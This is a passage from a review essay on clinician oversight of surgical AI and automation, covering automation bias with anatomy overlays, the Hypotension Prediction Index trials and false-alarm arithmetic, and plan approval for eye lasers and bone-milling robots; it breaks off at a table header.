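Gallbladder surgery could be more or less vulnerable than colonoscopy. It could be less vulnerable because a surgeon has to work out the anatomy in every operation, with or without the coloured overlay, whereas a colonoscopist searches for something that may not be there. It could be more vulnerable because the software is likely to fail in the bleeding, inflamed cases that developers often left out of their data, so surgeons would lose the guidance when they most need their unaided skill. Trainees who have always had the overlay may never have built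 that skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) proposes testing whether performance holds up once the guidance is removed. Hospitals could do this by scheduling some operations without the overlay.

### Remedies

Training is the easiest remedy to require and probably the weakest on its own. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training in AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Everyone in the trial had this training, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it. General lessons about AI may also be the wrong kind of training. Cosma and colleagues recommend showing surgeons examples of the system's own false alarms and misses, which would at least teach them where to look for errors. A surgeon who knows that the green zone tends to follow the instrument can take a second or two to withdraw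 the instrument and see whether the colours change.

The evidence for explanations is better, but it has complications. Adding heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the AI, roughly halved the bias in the mammography study, from 36.1% to 17.8%. But the radiologists used heatmaps in the last of three sessions, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, coloured overlays increased trust in the AI, which helps only when the AI is right. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, from October 2026, warns that surgeons may be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. The surgeons in that study also judged a still image, whereas during dissection they would have to divide their attention between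 the heatmap and the colours it was supposed to explain.

Displaying uncertainty suits surgery better because the surgeon can take it in at a glance. Some of the surgeons Lia and colleagues interviewed wanted to see colours only at 90% confidence or higher, while others wanted a yellow zone as a signal to slow down. Endo and colleagues had already made their markings fade as the model's confidence fell. These displays depend on accurate confidence estimates, and Cosma and colleagues found that developers rarely report whether theirs are accurate. Hiding uncertain areas is also risky because a surgeon may take the absence of red as permission to proceed. None of these studies tested whether an uncertainty display helps surgeons reject wrong guidance.

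The mammography results are disappointing for the idea of asking for the surgeon's judgement first, which sounds the most promising because a surgeon who has committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. Radiologists who gave their own reading before seeing the AI's still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), only slightly less often than when the AI's came first. Asking for the person's judgement first also doesn't help when the person and the AI are both wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites a study of ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors.

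In gallbladder surgery, it may still be worth having surgeons make their own judgement before they see the overlay, because this takes only a few seconds and fits into the pause before clipping. The surgeon could withdraw the instruments, name the two structures aloud, and only then switch on the overlay. If the overlay doesn't match the surgeon's judgement, the surgeon should stop and get more information. Going with whichever seems more confident would reintroduce automation bias.

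As in sinus surgery, that information should come from an independent source. An X-ray of the bile ducts or a fluorescent dye can reveal a duct that the ordinary camera view doesn't show. One surgeon in the interviews by Lia and colleagues suggested a cheaper arrangement for teaching hospitals, in which the trainee operates with the AI overlay while the supervisor watches the plain video. However, the supervisor could still fall for the same visual illusion as the trainee, and many hospitals have no second surgeon in the room.

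## Blood pressure warnings during surgery: what alarms add to oversight

An alarm alerts clinicians to a problem that surgeons using a navigation display or a coloured overlay would have to notice themselves. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by the American company Edwards Lifesciences for its patient monitors, alerts the anaesthetist when a patient's blood pressure seems likely to fall too low. The anaesthetist then has a few minutes to check and treat the patient, far longer than a surgeon has when an instrument is moving towards an artery. But there may be nothing abnormal to see yet, which makes it hard to tell a correct warning from a false one.

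### How the index works

Blood pressure often falls during surgery, because anaesthetic drugs relax the blood vessels and the patient may be losing blood. Anaesthetists track mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The index predicts hypotension, which its developers defined as a mean pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. According to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, patients with hypotension during surgery have higher rates of kidney failure, heart damage and death afterwards. This doesn't prove the low pressure caused the harm, since sicker patients are also more likely to have low pressure.

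The software analyzes the continuous curve of pressure in an artery, measured through a thin tube in the wrist or with a cuff around a finger. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) reports that the developers examined 3,022 features of this curve and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. The software combines these by logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The monitor shows a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number means hypotension is more likely. Edwards keeps the exact model secret.

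Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) describe two stages of alert in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. The monitor makes a sound when the index reaches 85. If the index stays there for 40 seconds, a pop-up window suggests treatment.

Rellum and colleagues analysed recordings from 91 operations in which the clinicians could not see the index. Hypotension followed 31% of the alerts at 85 and 56% of the pop-ups, so an index of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of hypotension. The test was strict, because an alert counted as correct only if it lasted until the pressure fell. They left out alerts that ended because someone had apparently treated the patient.

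The developers trained the index on readings taken 5, 10 and 15 minutes before hypotension, but Rellum and colleagues found that correct pop-ups appeared an average of 2.6 minutes before the fall in pressure. In that time an anaesthetist can check that the sensor is reading properly, look for bleeding, ask the surgeon what is happening and inject a drug. Extra fluid may take longer to run in.

Harm does not necessarily begin when blood pressure falls to 65 mmHg, so the time to harm is probably longer than the warning time. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, point out that nobody knows exactly how long hypotension must last to cause damage. An ordinary alarm at 65 mmHg may therefore also leave enough time to prevent harm, so researchers have to show that the extra minutes from an earlier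 warning help the patient.

### Trials from 2020 to 2026

The two best-known early trials, both from 2020, gave opposite results. Wijnberge and colleagues ran one of them, the HYPE trial, in Amsterdam. OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020) describes it as a preliminary study of 68 patients, 34 in each group. The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports that patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when the anaesthetist had the index, compared with 32.7 minutes without it.

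The difference is large, but the index may not account for all of it. *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020) tested the warning together with a treatment protocol, and the clinicians knew which patients were in which group. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that extra attention to blood pressure could explain such results, and that an ordinary alarm set at 75 mmHg might have the same effect.

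Maheshwari and colleagues enrolled 214 patients and found no difference in the amount of hypotension. Clinicians had left many of the alerts untreated. Rellum and colleagues infer that the index reduces hypotension only if staff act on enough of its alerts. That is plausible, but the clinicians may also have had good reasons to ignore alerts, since many are false. The result is a reason not to count an alarm alone as oversight, because an alarm helps the patient only if someone acts on it.

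The largest trial so far, by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, examined how patients fared after surgery. It included 917 people having major abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all of which had already used the index. Clinicians followed a treatment protocol for one group whenever the index exceeded 80 and gave the other group their usual care. Edwards supplied no equipment for the trial and took no part in the analysis.

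| Outcome | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |

The difference in drug use was statistically significant, but none of the differences in outcomes were. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The result is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase.

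The trial also can't show why the outcomes were so similar. The researchers did not record how much hypotension the patients had or how often clinicians followed the protocol. Perhaps clinicians ignored the alerts, or responded to them without preventing much hypotension, or prevented hypotension that would not have injured the kidneys anyway. Nearly half the patients in usual care also had advanced blood-flow monitoring, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

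*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients, including the large one. Using the index to guide treatment shortened hypotension by about 20 minutes, but did not significantly reduce kidney injury, complications, deaths or time in hospital. The 20-minute figure comes from the seven smaller trials (617 patients), and the researchers rated these measurements at high risk of bias because the clinicians knew which patients' treatment was guided by the index. The large trial provided 917 of the 1,310 patients in the kidney injury analysis, so the pooled result is a weak independent check on that trial.

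Two smaller trials also found that the index reduced hypotension. *Year in Review 2025* summarises a trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery, in which five patients with the index had kidney injury, compared with three without it. Results were better in *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a trial of 100 women having planned caesareans. The index group also had less nausea and vomiting, which mattered to them directly because they were awake.

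Edwards Lifesciences started a larger trial of its own, the *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, but the registry lists it as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

Anaesthetists who respond to the index probably prevent some hypotension, but no trial has shown that this protects the patient's organs, which is harder to prove and matters more.

### Whether the index improves on the current blood pressure

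An anaesthetist can already see the blood pressure and set an alarm on it, so the index is useful only if it gives a better warning than these do. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the developers' choice of data made it impossible to judge whether it does.

The developers took their examples of danger from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, whatever the pressure was then. They took their examples of safety from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. No safe example could therefore have a pressure below 75, so in this data a model could predict hypotension at any pressure below 75 and always be right. In real operations, many patients drop to 72 mmHg and recover.

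Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the group without hypotension. A model tested on the remaining patients could predict hypotension for everyone under 60 and never be wrong. They noticed the problem because the published results seemed too good. At one threshold, the index caught more than 60% of events with practically no false alarms. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial in the same journal, called such accuracy possible but "arguably unlikely" in an operating room, where bleeding or a surgeon's movement can change blood pressure at any time.

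If the criticism is right, the data selection inflated the test scores and also made the model more likely to repeat the current pressure. The review of AI for surgical patients cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the pressure at the same moment had a rank correlation of 0.99. A value of 1 would mean that the two always put readings in the same order of risk.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) gave the makers' reply in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Several of the researchers worked for Edwards, which paid the publication fee. They reanalysed data from 2,022 patients, this time starting from each reading outside an episode of hypotension and looking forward to see whether one followed. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reading before hypotension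 scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen reading that hypotension did not follow. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

The index scored 0.923 for predicting hypotension within the next five minutes, down from 0.957 with the original method. That is still high, which supports the makers' view that selected data do not account for most of the accuracy. But current blood pressure scored 0.932 in the same analysis, so the reply also strengthens the complaint that the index adds little.

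Davies and colleagues have several arguments against this reading:

- Anything that changes gradually predicts itself. Heart rate also predicts low heart rate well, because a falling value has to pass through the values just above the limit.
- The index is not a copy of the pressure. At 75 mmHg it ranged from 7 to 98, and none of its 23 features is the pressure itself.
- An alarm on pressure alone would cause too much treatment. Hypotension followed within 15 minutes in only 18% of the cases in which the pressure was 72 mmHg, so treating every such reading would be wrong 82% of the time.
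- When they compared how the two methods sorted readings into safe and dangerous, the index did better by 7.6%, or by 45% if they gave ten times as much weight to avoiding false alarms.

The current pressure predicts so well because pressure changes gradually, but that doesn't make it a worse alarm. The range from 7 to 98 shows that the index contains other information, but we can't tell whether that information helps by looking at the 82% figure without a matching figure for the index. Mulder and colleagues provide a fairer comparison in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (2024). Hypotension followed 31.9% of the index's standard alarms and 32.9% of alarms from a plain threshold of 72 mmHg. They conclude that the plain alarm could replace the index.

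The recordings that Rellum and colleagues analysed allow a more detailed comparison:

| Alarm rule | Average warning before hypotension | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
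| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

Most of the pop-up's advantage over plain alarms seems to come from waiting, which filters out brief dips and needs no machine learning. When Rellum and colleagues delayed the 72 mmHg alarm by 40 seconds too, half of its alarms were correct and the difference in warning time disappeared. They still prefer the index for now, because a plain alarm with a 40-second delay is not yet available in hospitals and nobody has tested it on patients.

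*Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial that should eventually show whether the plain alarm is at least nearly as good in practice as the index.

If the two turn out equal, the plain alarm would be the better choice for oversight, because an anaesthetist who hears it knows why it sounded and can check the number against the patient. Nobody at the operating table can work out how a secret formula with 23 features reached a score of 85.

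### The arithmetic of false alarms

An alarm can be accurate by the usual measures and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a three-hour operation is divided into 180 one-minute windows, and hypotension follows 5% of them. The alarm has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, so it sounds in 85% of the windows followed by hypotension and stays silent in 85% of the others.

- Hypotension lies ahead in 9 windows, and the alarm sounds in 85% of these, or 7.65.
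- The other 171 windows are safe, but the alarm sounds in 15% of them, or 25.65.
- That makes about 33 alerts, of which fewer than 8 are correct.

The positive predictive value is 7.65 divided by 33.3, or 23%, and this is the share of alarms that are followed by the event they warn of. Safe windows outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate in safe windows can produce more false alarms than there are real events.

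Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity below are also invented:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Dangerous windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 8.6 | 51.3 | 14% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 85% | 85% | 7.7 | 25.7 | 23% | 1.4 |
| High | 60% | 95% | 5.4 | 8.6 | 39% | 3.6 |

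The low threshold catches nearly every dangerous window, but six alerts in seven are false. The high threshold produces only 14 alerts in three hours but misses four dangerous windows in ten. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alert does compared with a missed event, which can't be determined from a formula for accuracy.

The same threshold can also perform differently in other patients. In *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension*, a study of 282 patients in recovery and intensive care, an index of 85 had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79%. In the invented operation, those figures would give 9 correct alerts and 36 false ones.

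How often hypotension occurs matters just as much. If it followed only 1% of the windows, as it might in a healthy patient having minor surgery, the middle threshold would have a positive predictive value of 5%. Davies and colleagues object to judging algorithms by this value because even an excellent algorithm scores badly when the event is rare. They are right if the aim is to compare algorithms, but an anaesthetist needs the value to judge whether an alert is likely to be real.

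The example oversimplifies by treating each minute as independent. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* explains that successive values of the index are nearly the same, so one alert usually lasts through many readings. If thirty-three windows contain an alert, the alarm could have sounded only five or ten times.

An earlier warning usually brings more false alarms. In the recordings that Rellum and colleagues analysed, raising the plain alarm's threshold from 70 to 75 mmHg nearly doubled the average warning time, from 1.8 to 3.5 minutes, but cut the share of correct alarms from 32% to 20%. The anaesthetist had more time to check each alarm, but got about four false alarms for every correct one instead of two. Pressure falls to 75 mmHg more often than it goes on to reach 65, and an earlier alarm leaves more time for it to recover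 without treatment.

### Alarms in a busy operating room

A new warning would add to the many alarms that already sound during surgery. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reported 11.7 alarms per patient. The rate was 7.4 alarms an hour on weekdays and 12.6 at weekends, when the unit did only emergency operations. An earlier study of gynaecological surgery had found 25 an hour. If each of the 33 alerts in the invented example made a separate sound, they would add 11 an hour, more than doubling the weekday rate.

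Clinicians silenced or acknowledged only 19% of the alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many needed action, since some alarms stop by themselves and an anaesthetist may treat the patient without touching the monitor. But clinicians had changed the preset limits for only 1.9% of the alarms about the patient's condition, which suggests that many sounded at limits nobody had chosen for that patient.

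How often staff act on alarms is better documented in intensive care than in surgery. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* recorded 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, about one every 88 seconds at each occupied bed, and staff acted on 5% of them. Blood pressure caused 46% of the alarms that needed no action, more than any other measurement. An older study by Lawless, described in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, classed 68% of 2,176 alarms as false and 26% as the result of staff handling the patient or equipment, while 5% led to a change in treatment.

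In an operating room, the anaesthetist stays with one patient and often knows what set off an alarm. Alarm fatigue is still a problem, because people who hear many irrelevant alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since the person trusts the machine too little, but it can also lead to mistakes when the machine is right.

It is also a fairly reasonable response. An anaesthetist who spent one minute investigating each of the 33 alerts would use 33 minutes of a three-hour operation, almost 26 of them on false alerts. The anaesthetist might miss something else during that time. A rule that required staff to investigate every alert could make the patient less safe.

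Alarm designers try to limit the problem by making urgent alarms sound and look different. The priorities in the international alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, depend on how serious the harm could be as well as how soon it could begin:

| Possible harm | Within seconds to several minutes | After several to many minutes | After many minutes to hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | High | High | Medium |
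| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm signal |

A high-priority alarm requires an immediate response, a medium-priority alarm requires a prompt one, and a low-priority alarm requires only that staff be aware. Severe hypotension can cause permanent injury, so a warning of it would be high or medium priority. But predictions fit this scheme awkwardly because the table doesn't include how likely an alarm is to be wrong. If a monitor gave every prediction a high priority, a warning that is wrong two times in three would sound as urgent as an alarm for a stopped heart.

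It would make more sense for the alarm to start quietly and become more urgent if the pressure actually falls. The index instead sounds at once, when most alerts are false, and shows a more reliable pop-up 40 seconds later. Rellum and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could drop the immediate alert. Waiting 40 seconds shortens the warning time but spares the anaesthetist many checks.

### Who should receive an alert, and whether it should name an action

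A blood pressure warning should normally go to the anaesthetist, who can treat the problem and see the other monitors. Sending it to the surgeon as well would interrupt delicate work, usually for nothing. But when the surgeon is about to cause a fall in pressure, a spoken warning from the surgeon could come earlier than any alarm. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* notes that the developers left out hypotension caused by events such as clamping a blood vessel or repositioning the patient, so the index can't be relied on to anticipate such a fall.

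If the anaesthetist suspects that bleeding or pressure on a vein caused an alert, the surgeon needs to know, because the remedy may be to pause the operation. Hospitals could decide in advance which alerts the anaesthetist announces aloud. The surgeon would then hear the alerts that matter and be spared most false alarms.

It is harder to decide whether an alert should also name a treatment. An alert that only warns of danger helps the anaesthetist notice it sooner, but the anaesthetist must still find the cause. Low pressure may need fluid if the heart is not filling properly, a drug that tightens the vessels if they are too relaxed, or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. Giving the wrong treatment loses the time gained by the warning. The monitor can display measurements that help distinguish these causes, and the protocol in the trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues used them to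 recommend a treatment.

A recommendation shortens the decision, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to lead to unnecessary treatment. In the index group of that trial, patients who received ephedrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, had a median dose of 30 mg, compared with 18 mg in usual care. In an earlier trial by Tsoumpa and colleagues, which Enevoldsen and Vistisen cite, patients treated with the index spent more time with high blood pressure. HYPE did not find more episodes of high pressure, so overtreatment isn't inevitable. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues suspect that standard treatments may also suit some patients poorly, and that better outcomes may require treatment tailored to each patient.

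The protocol in the lung surgery trial offers a sensible compromise. When the index reached 70, clinicians first checked whether the patient was likely to respond to fluid, and continued the fluid only if it increased the amount of blood the heart pumped with each beat by at least 10%. If fluid did not help and the heart was pumping too little blood, they gave a drug to make it pump harder. They gave a drug to tighten the blood vessels only if the heart was pumping enough and blood pressure was actually at 65 mmHg or below. A false alert could still lead to unneeded fluid, but not to a vessel-tightening drug while blood pressure was normal.

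## Eye lasers and bone-cutting robots: approving the plan before the machine acts

An anaesthetist who hears a blood pressure alarm decides how to respond, but in laser eye surgery and some joint replacements, the machine removes tissue by itself. Surgeons have accepted this for more than 25 years. They do much of their oversight before the machine starts, when they check and approve a plan.

These machines follow fixed programs and don't use machine learning to decide what to remove. One eye laser's software plans the treatment by ray tracing, which calculates how light passes through the patient's eye. A bone-milling robot follows its planned path. Gumbs and colleagues call this autonomy "programmed rather than learned". These machines may not qualify as AI under the AI Act, but their record helps explain when a surgeon can safely leave the cutting to a machine.

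### Following the eye between pulses

In LASIK, an operation for short sight and other focusing errors, the surgeon lifts a thin flap on the front of the eye. An excimer laser then reshapes the cornea underneath with brief pulses of ultraviolet light. The WaveLight EX500 laser fires 500 pulses a second. Alcon's *WaveLight® EX500 ADDENDUM Procedure Manual INNOVEYES™ Treatments* (2025) gives the usual treatment time as 1.3 seconds per dioptre, the unit of lens strength. Correcting six dioptres therefore takes about 8 seconds and 3,900 pulses.

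The patient is awake and the eye keeps moving. Abdelmotaal, Mostafa and colleagues (2025), in *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis*, put the speed of the cornea at up to about 150 mm per second. The laser compensates in three steps:

1. An infrared camera photographs the eye, and software finds the centre of the pupil.
2. Mirrors redirect the beam to follow the pupil.
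3. The software checks the eye's position on the next image before it releases the pulse.

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the tracker works at 1,050 Hz, about twice the laser's firing rate, and each pulse covers a spot about 0.95 mm wide. Abdelmotaal and colleagues give the tracker's delay as 2.5 milliseconds at best. In that time, an eye moving at 150 mm per second travels about 0.4 mm, less than half the width of the spot.

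Slower eye trackers lead to larger errors. Arba-Mosquera and Aslanides (2012), in *Analysis of the effects of Eye-Tracker performance on the pulse positioning errors*, modelled a delay of about 15 milliseconds and found that single pulses could land up to 3.5 mm off target. They also found that errors roughly double if the laser fires faster than the tracker samples. The treatment as a whole is much better centred than its worst pulses because the eye moves in varying directions, so the errors partly cancel out.

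The laser also pauses by itself when the eye moves too far. CRST Europe's *Laser Frequency With the Schwind Eye Tracker*, a 2006 account by a surgeon who advised the maker, puts the limit at 1.5 mm from the starting position. If the surgeon is still pressing the pedal when the eye returns, the treatment resumes automatically. A Bausch & Lomb laser of the same period had the same limit for sideways movement, and also paused if the eye moved too far towards or away from the beam, according to CRST Europe's *Active Rotational Eye Tracker Corrects for Intraoperative Rotation*.

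### What the pedal can stop

The surgeon fires the laser by holding down a foot pedal. Releasing the pedal interrupts the treatment, so a surgeon who faints or steps back stops the laser without having to decide anything.

Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, measured how quickly 47 medical students and eye surgeons looking through a surgical microscope could release a pedal when a green light came on. They took 329 milliseconds on average. The pedal, which came from a different kind of eye surgery, took another 64 milliseconds to spring back fully.

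| Event | Time | Pulses at 500 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tracker delay | 2.5 ms | About 1 |
| Eye moves 1.5 mm at 150 mm per second | 10 ms | 5 |
| Person sees a light and releases the pedal | 329 ms | 165 |
| Person releases the pedal and it springs back | 393 ms | 196 |

At 1.3 seconds per dioptre, 393 milliseconds of treatment corresponds to about 0.3 dioptres on average, slightly more than the usual step between two strengths of glasses. A laser pedal may switch off before it has sprung back fully, which would save some of that time. But surgeons might react more slowly than the volunteers, who were waiting for one obvious signal, and the researchers discarded any response slower than half a second. Responses also take longer if the foot isn't already on the right pedal. In *Foot‐Pedal Monitoring Camera Improves Pedal Operation During Simulated Therapeutic Endoscopy*, operators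 took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which is a good reason to have the surgeon hold the pedal down throughout.

The surgeon therefore can't protect the patient from a sudden eye movement, so the tracker has to. The pedal helps with slower problems, such as fluid running towards the treated area or a patient becoming distressed. A pause does little harm because the laser resumes exactly where it stopped, although the exposed tissue may dry out during a long one. Most of the 2,435 treatments that Abdelmotaal and colleagues studied had no breaks, but a few had as many as eight. The researchers did not separate the surgeons' pauses from the automatic ones.

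The pedal doesn't help if the plan is wrong, because the laser looks the same whether it is making the right correction or the wrong one. Alcon warns that inaccurate data will lead to an inaccurate treatment, and makes the surgeon solely responsible for the data. The company recommends at least four measurements of how the eye bends light and two of the cornea's shape, and tells surgeons to exclude outliers. It also recommends checking the details again with the patient and the staff, and none of these steps has to be done in seconds.

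Some limits apply whatever the surgeon approves. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* for another laser, the MEL 80, describes a control unit that the surgeon cannot access and software lockouts that restrict which treatments the laser will perform. The WaveLight only displays a warning if the plan would leave less than 250 microns of tissue under the flap, which increases the risk that the cornea will later bulge. The surgeon can then confirm the plan anyway or choose another. A lockout protects better against a hurried surgeon's mistakes, but a warning allows for judgement if there is time.

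### How a robot mills bone

Bone is easier to work on than an eye because it hardly changes shape and the team can hold the leg still. ROBODOC and its successor, the TSolution One, mill bone for hip and knee implants. Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application*, a summary of the FDA's clearance, describes the main parts of the knee version.

The surgeon first chooses the implant's position on a three-dimensional model of the bones, built from a CT scan. During the operation, the surgeon matches the model to the patient by touching the bone with a probe. Markers on the bone help restore this match if the leg moves. The robot's arm then cuts according to the plan. A handheld control has a stop button with a mechanical latch that keeps it pressed until someone releases it.

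The planned cut also sets a boundary, and the program keeps the cutter inside the bone that the surgeon approved for removal. With other robots, the surgeon holds the tool and the robot restrains it at the boundary. According to *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026), such boundaries can keep both the surgeon and the robot out of dangerous areas, provided the registration is accurate.

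A boundary around the bone may not protect the tissue next to it. The tendon below the kneecap runs close to the bone that the robot removes, so staff have to hold it out of the way. If the tendon slips into the cutter's path, the robot can injure it without leaving the permitted zone. Someone has to notice and press the button, and may have very little time to do so.

### ROBODOC's record

*A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports on the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements, in Frankfurt. The leg's alignment matched the plan in 97 patients and was within one degree of it in the other three. Surgeons had to finish five of the operations by hand because of technical problems.

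Other teams had to abandon the robot more often. Most of the knee figures below come from *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022). The hip figure comes from a randomised trial by Honl and colleagues, summarised in *Evidence for robots*.

| Operations | Attempted with the robot | Abandoned or finished by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC knees, Frankfurt | 100 | 5 |
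| ROBODOC knees, 2011 study | 62 or 100 | 22 |
| ROBODOC knees, 2016 randomised trial | 31 | 3 |
| Knees with CASPAR, a similar robot | 70 | 1 |
| ROBODOC hips, randomised trial | 74 | 13 (18%) |

The total number of patients in the 2011 study is unclear because Nogalo and colleagues list 62 but give percentages that imply 100. Surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 operations. In 12 of these, they stopped before it had cut any bone, so the earlier steps gave them a chance to find problems before cutting began. In the other ten, milling had already begun, and they had to continue with the bone partly cut. A hospital therefore needs ordinary instruments ready and a surgeon who can still use them.

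A stop usually delays surgery rather than injuring the patient. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analysed 521 problem reports sent to the FDA from 2017 to 2021, covering robotic hip replacement in general. Staff switched to manual surgery in 13% of them and cancelled no operations. Reported delays averaged 18 minutes. About 14% of the reports mentioned an injury to the patient but, like the TruDi reports, they don't show how often injuries occur.

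The worst results come from the hip trial. According to *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, the new joint dislocated in 11 patients (18%) after robotic surgery and 3 (4%) after manual surgery. Nine patients (15%) in the robotic group needed another operation on the implant, compared with two (3%) in the manual group. The robotic group's percentages seem to leave out the 13 operations that surgeons finished by hand, which weakens the comparison, but 11 dislocations would still be 15% of all 74 robotic attempts.

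A later meta-analysis, *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, also found more dislocations with robots (4.4% against 0.7%). But the robotic group had only 12 dislocations, and nearly all of them came from Honl's trial if the meta-analysis included it. The figures don't show whether the plan, the milling or the way surgeons opened the hip caused the dislocations.

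Hand tools cause injuries too. In another ROBODOC study, five patients whose surgeons shaped the thigh bone by hand had fractures during the operation, significantly more than in the robotic group. *Robotic‐assisted hip and knee revision arthroplasty* reports that when surgeons used ROBODOC to clear old cement from the thigh bones of 19 patients, the robot did not pierce or break any of the bones.

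In knee surgery, Nogalo and colleagues found more accidental injuries with robots that cut by themselves than with those that guide the surgeon's hand. One trial recorded a ruptured kneecap tendon, a dislocated kneecap, two fractures and a nerve injury among 32 patients operated on with a robot. Another recorded two tendon abrasions among 50. The numbers are small, but one would expect tendon damage from a boundary based on bone. The TSolution One did better in a study of 115 patients, in which the researchers clearly attributed one complication to the device: a metal tack left in the thigh bone.

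### When the plan is right but the registration is wrong

A robot can carry out a correct plan in the wrong place. If the registration is off by 3 mm, the cut and the boundary meant to contain it will be off by 3 mm too. The robot still moves as smoothly as usual, so the person at the stop button has no reason to press it.

Cho and colleagues note that surgeons often notice and correct small misalignments from experience, while current robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the registration. In their earlier experiment on spine surgery, people who inspected how well a scan matched X-ray images could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify a registration. An automated check by another group failed in more than 6% of cases. Touching known points on the bone with a probe is probably still a useful test, with the same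 weaknesses as in sinus surgery.

Eye lasers have a similar problem with rotation. The surgeon's team measures the eye while the patient sits up, but the eye can turn slightly in its socket when the patient lies down. A tracker that follows only the centre of the pupil can hardly detect this, because the centre barely moves. The error matters when the laser is correcting astigmatism, where the cornea is more curved in one direction than another. If the laser applies the full correction at an angle *θ* from the right direction, the fraction of astigmatism left over is 2 sin *θ*, or 14% at 4 degrees and 35% at 10 degrees. *Distribution of static and dynamic cyclotorsion and influencing factors in FS-LASIK* (Ning, Mu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same figures.

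The laser compared images of the iris taken sitting and lying down, and corrected for any rotation between them. This worked in 316 of 392 eyes (80.6%). About one in ten of those eyes had turned by more than 6 degrees, enough to leave a fifth of the astigmatism untreated if the laser hadn't adjusted for it. When the comparison failed, the surgeon went ahead without it. That may have been reasonable for patients with little astigmatism, but the study didn't measure anyone's vision afterwards. The surgeon at least knew that the comparison had failed and could take time to decide, which wouldn't have been possible if a mismatch had gone undetected.

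### If a model changes the plan during the operation

Approving the plan in advance works for these machines because four conditions hold, but they would not all hold if a model revised the plan while the machine was cutting.

| Condition | Eye lasers and bone-milling robots | With a model that revises the plan |
|---|---|---|
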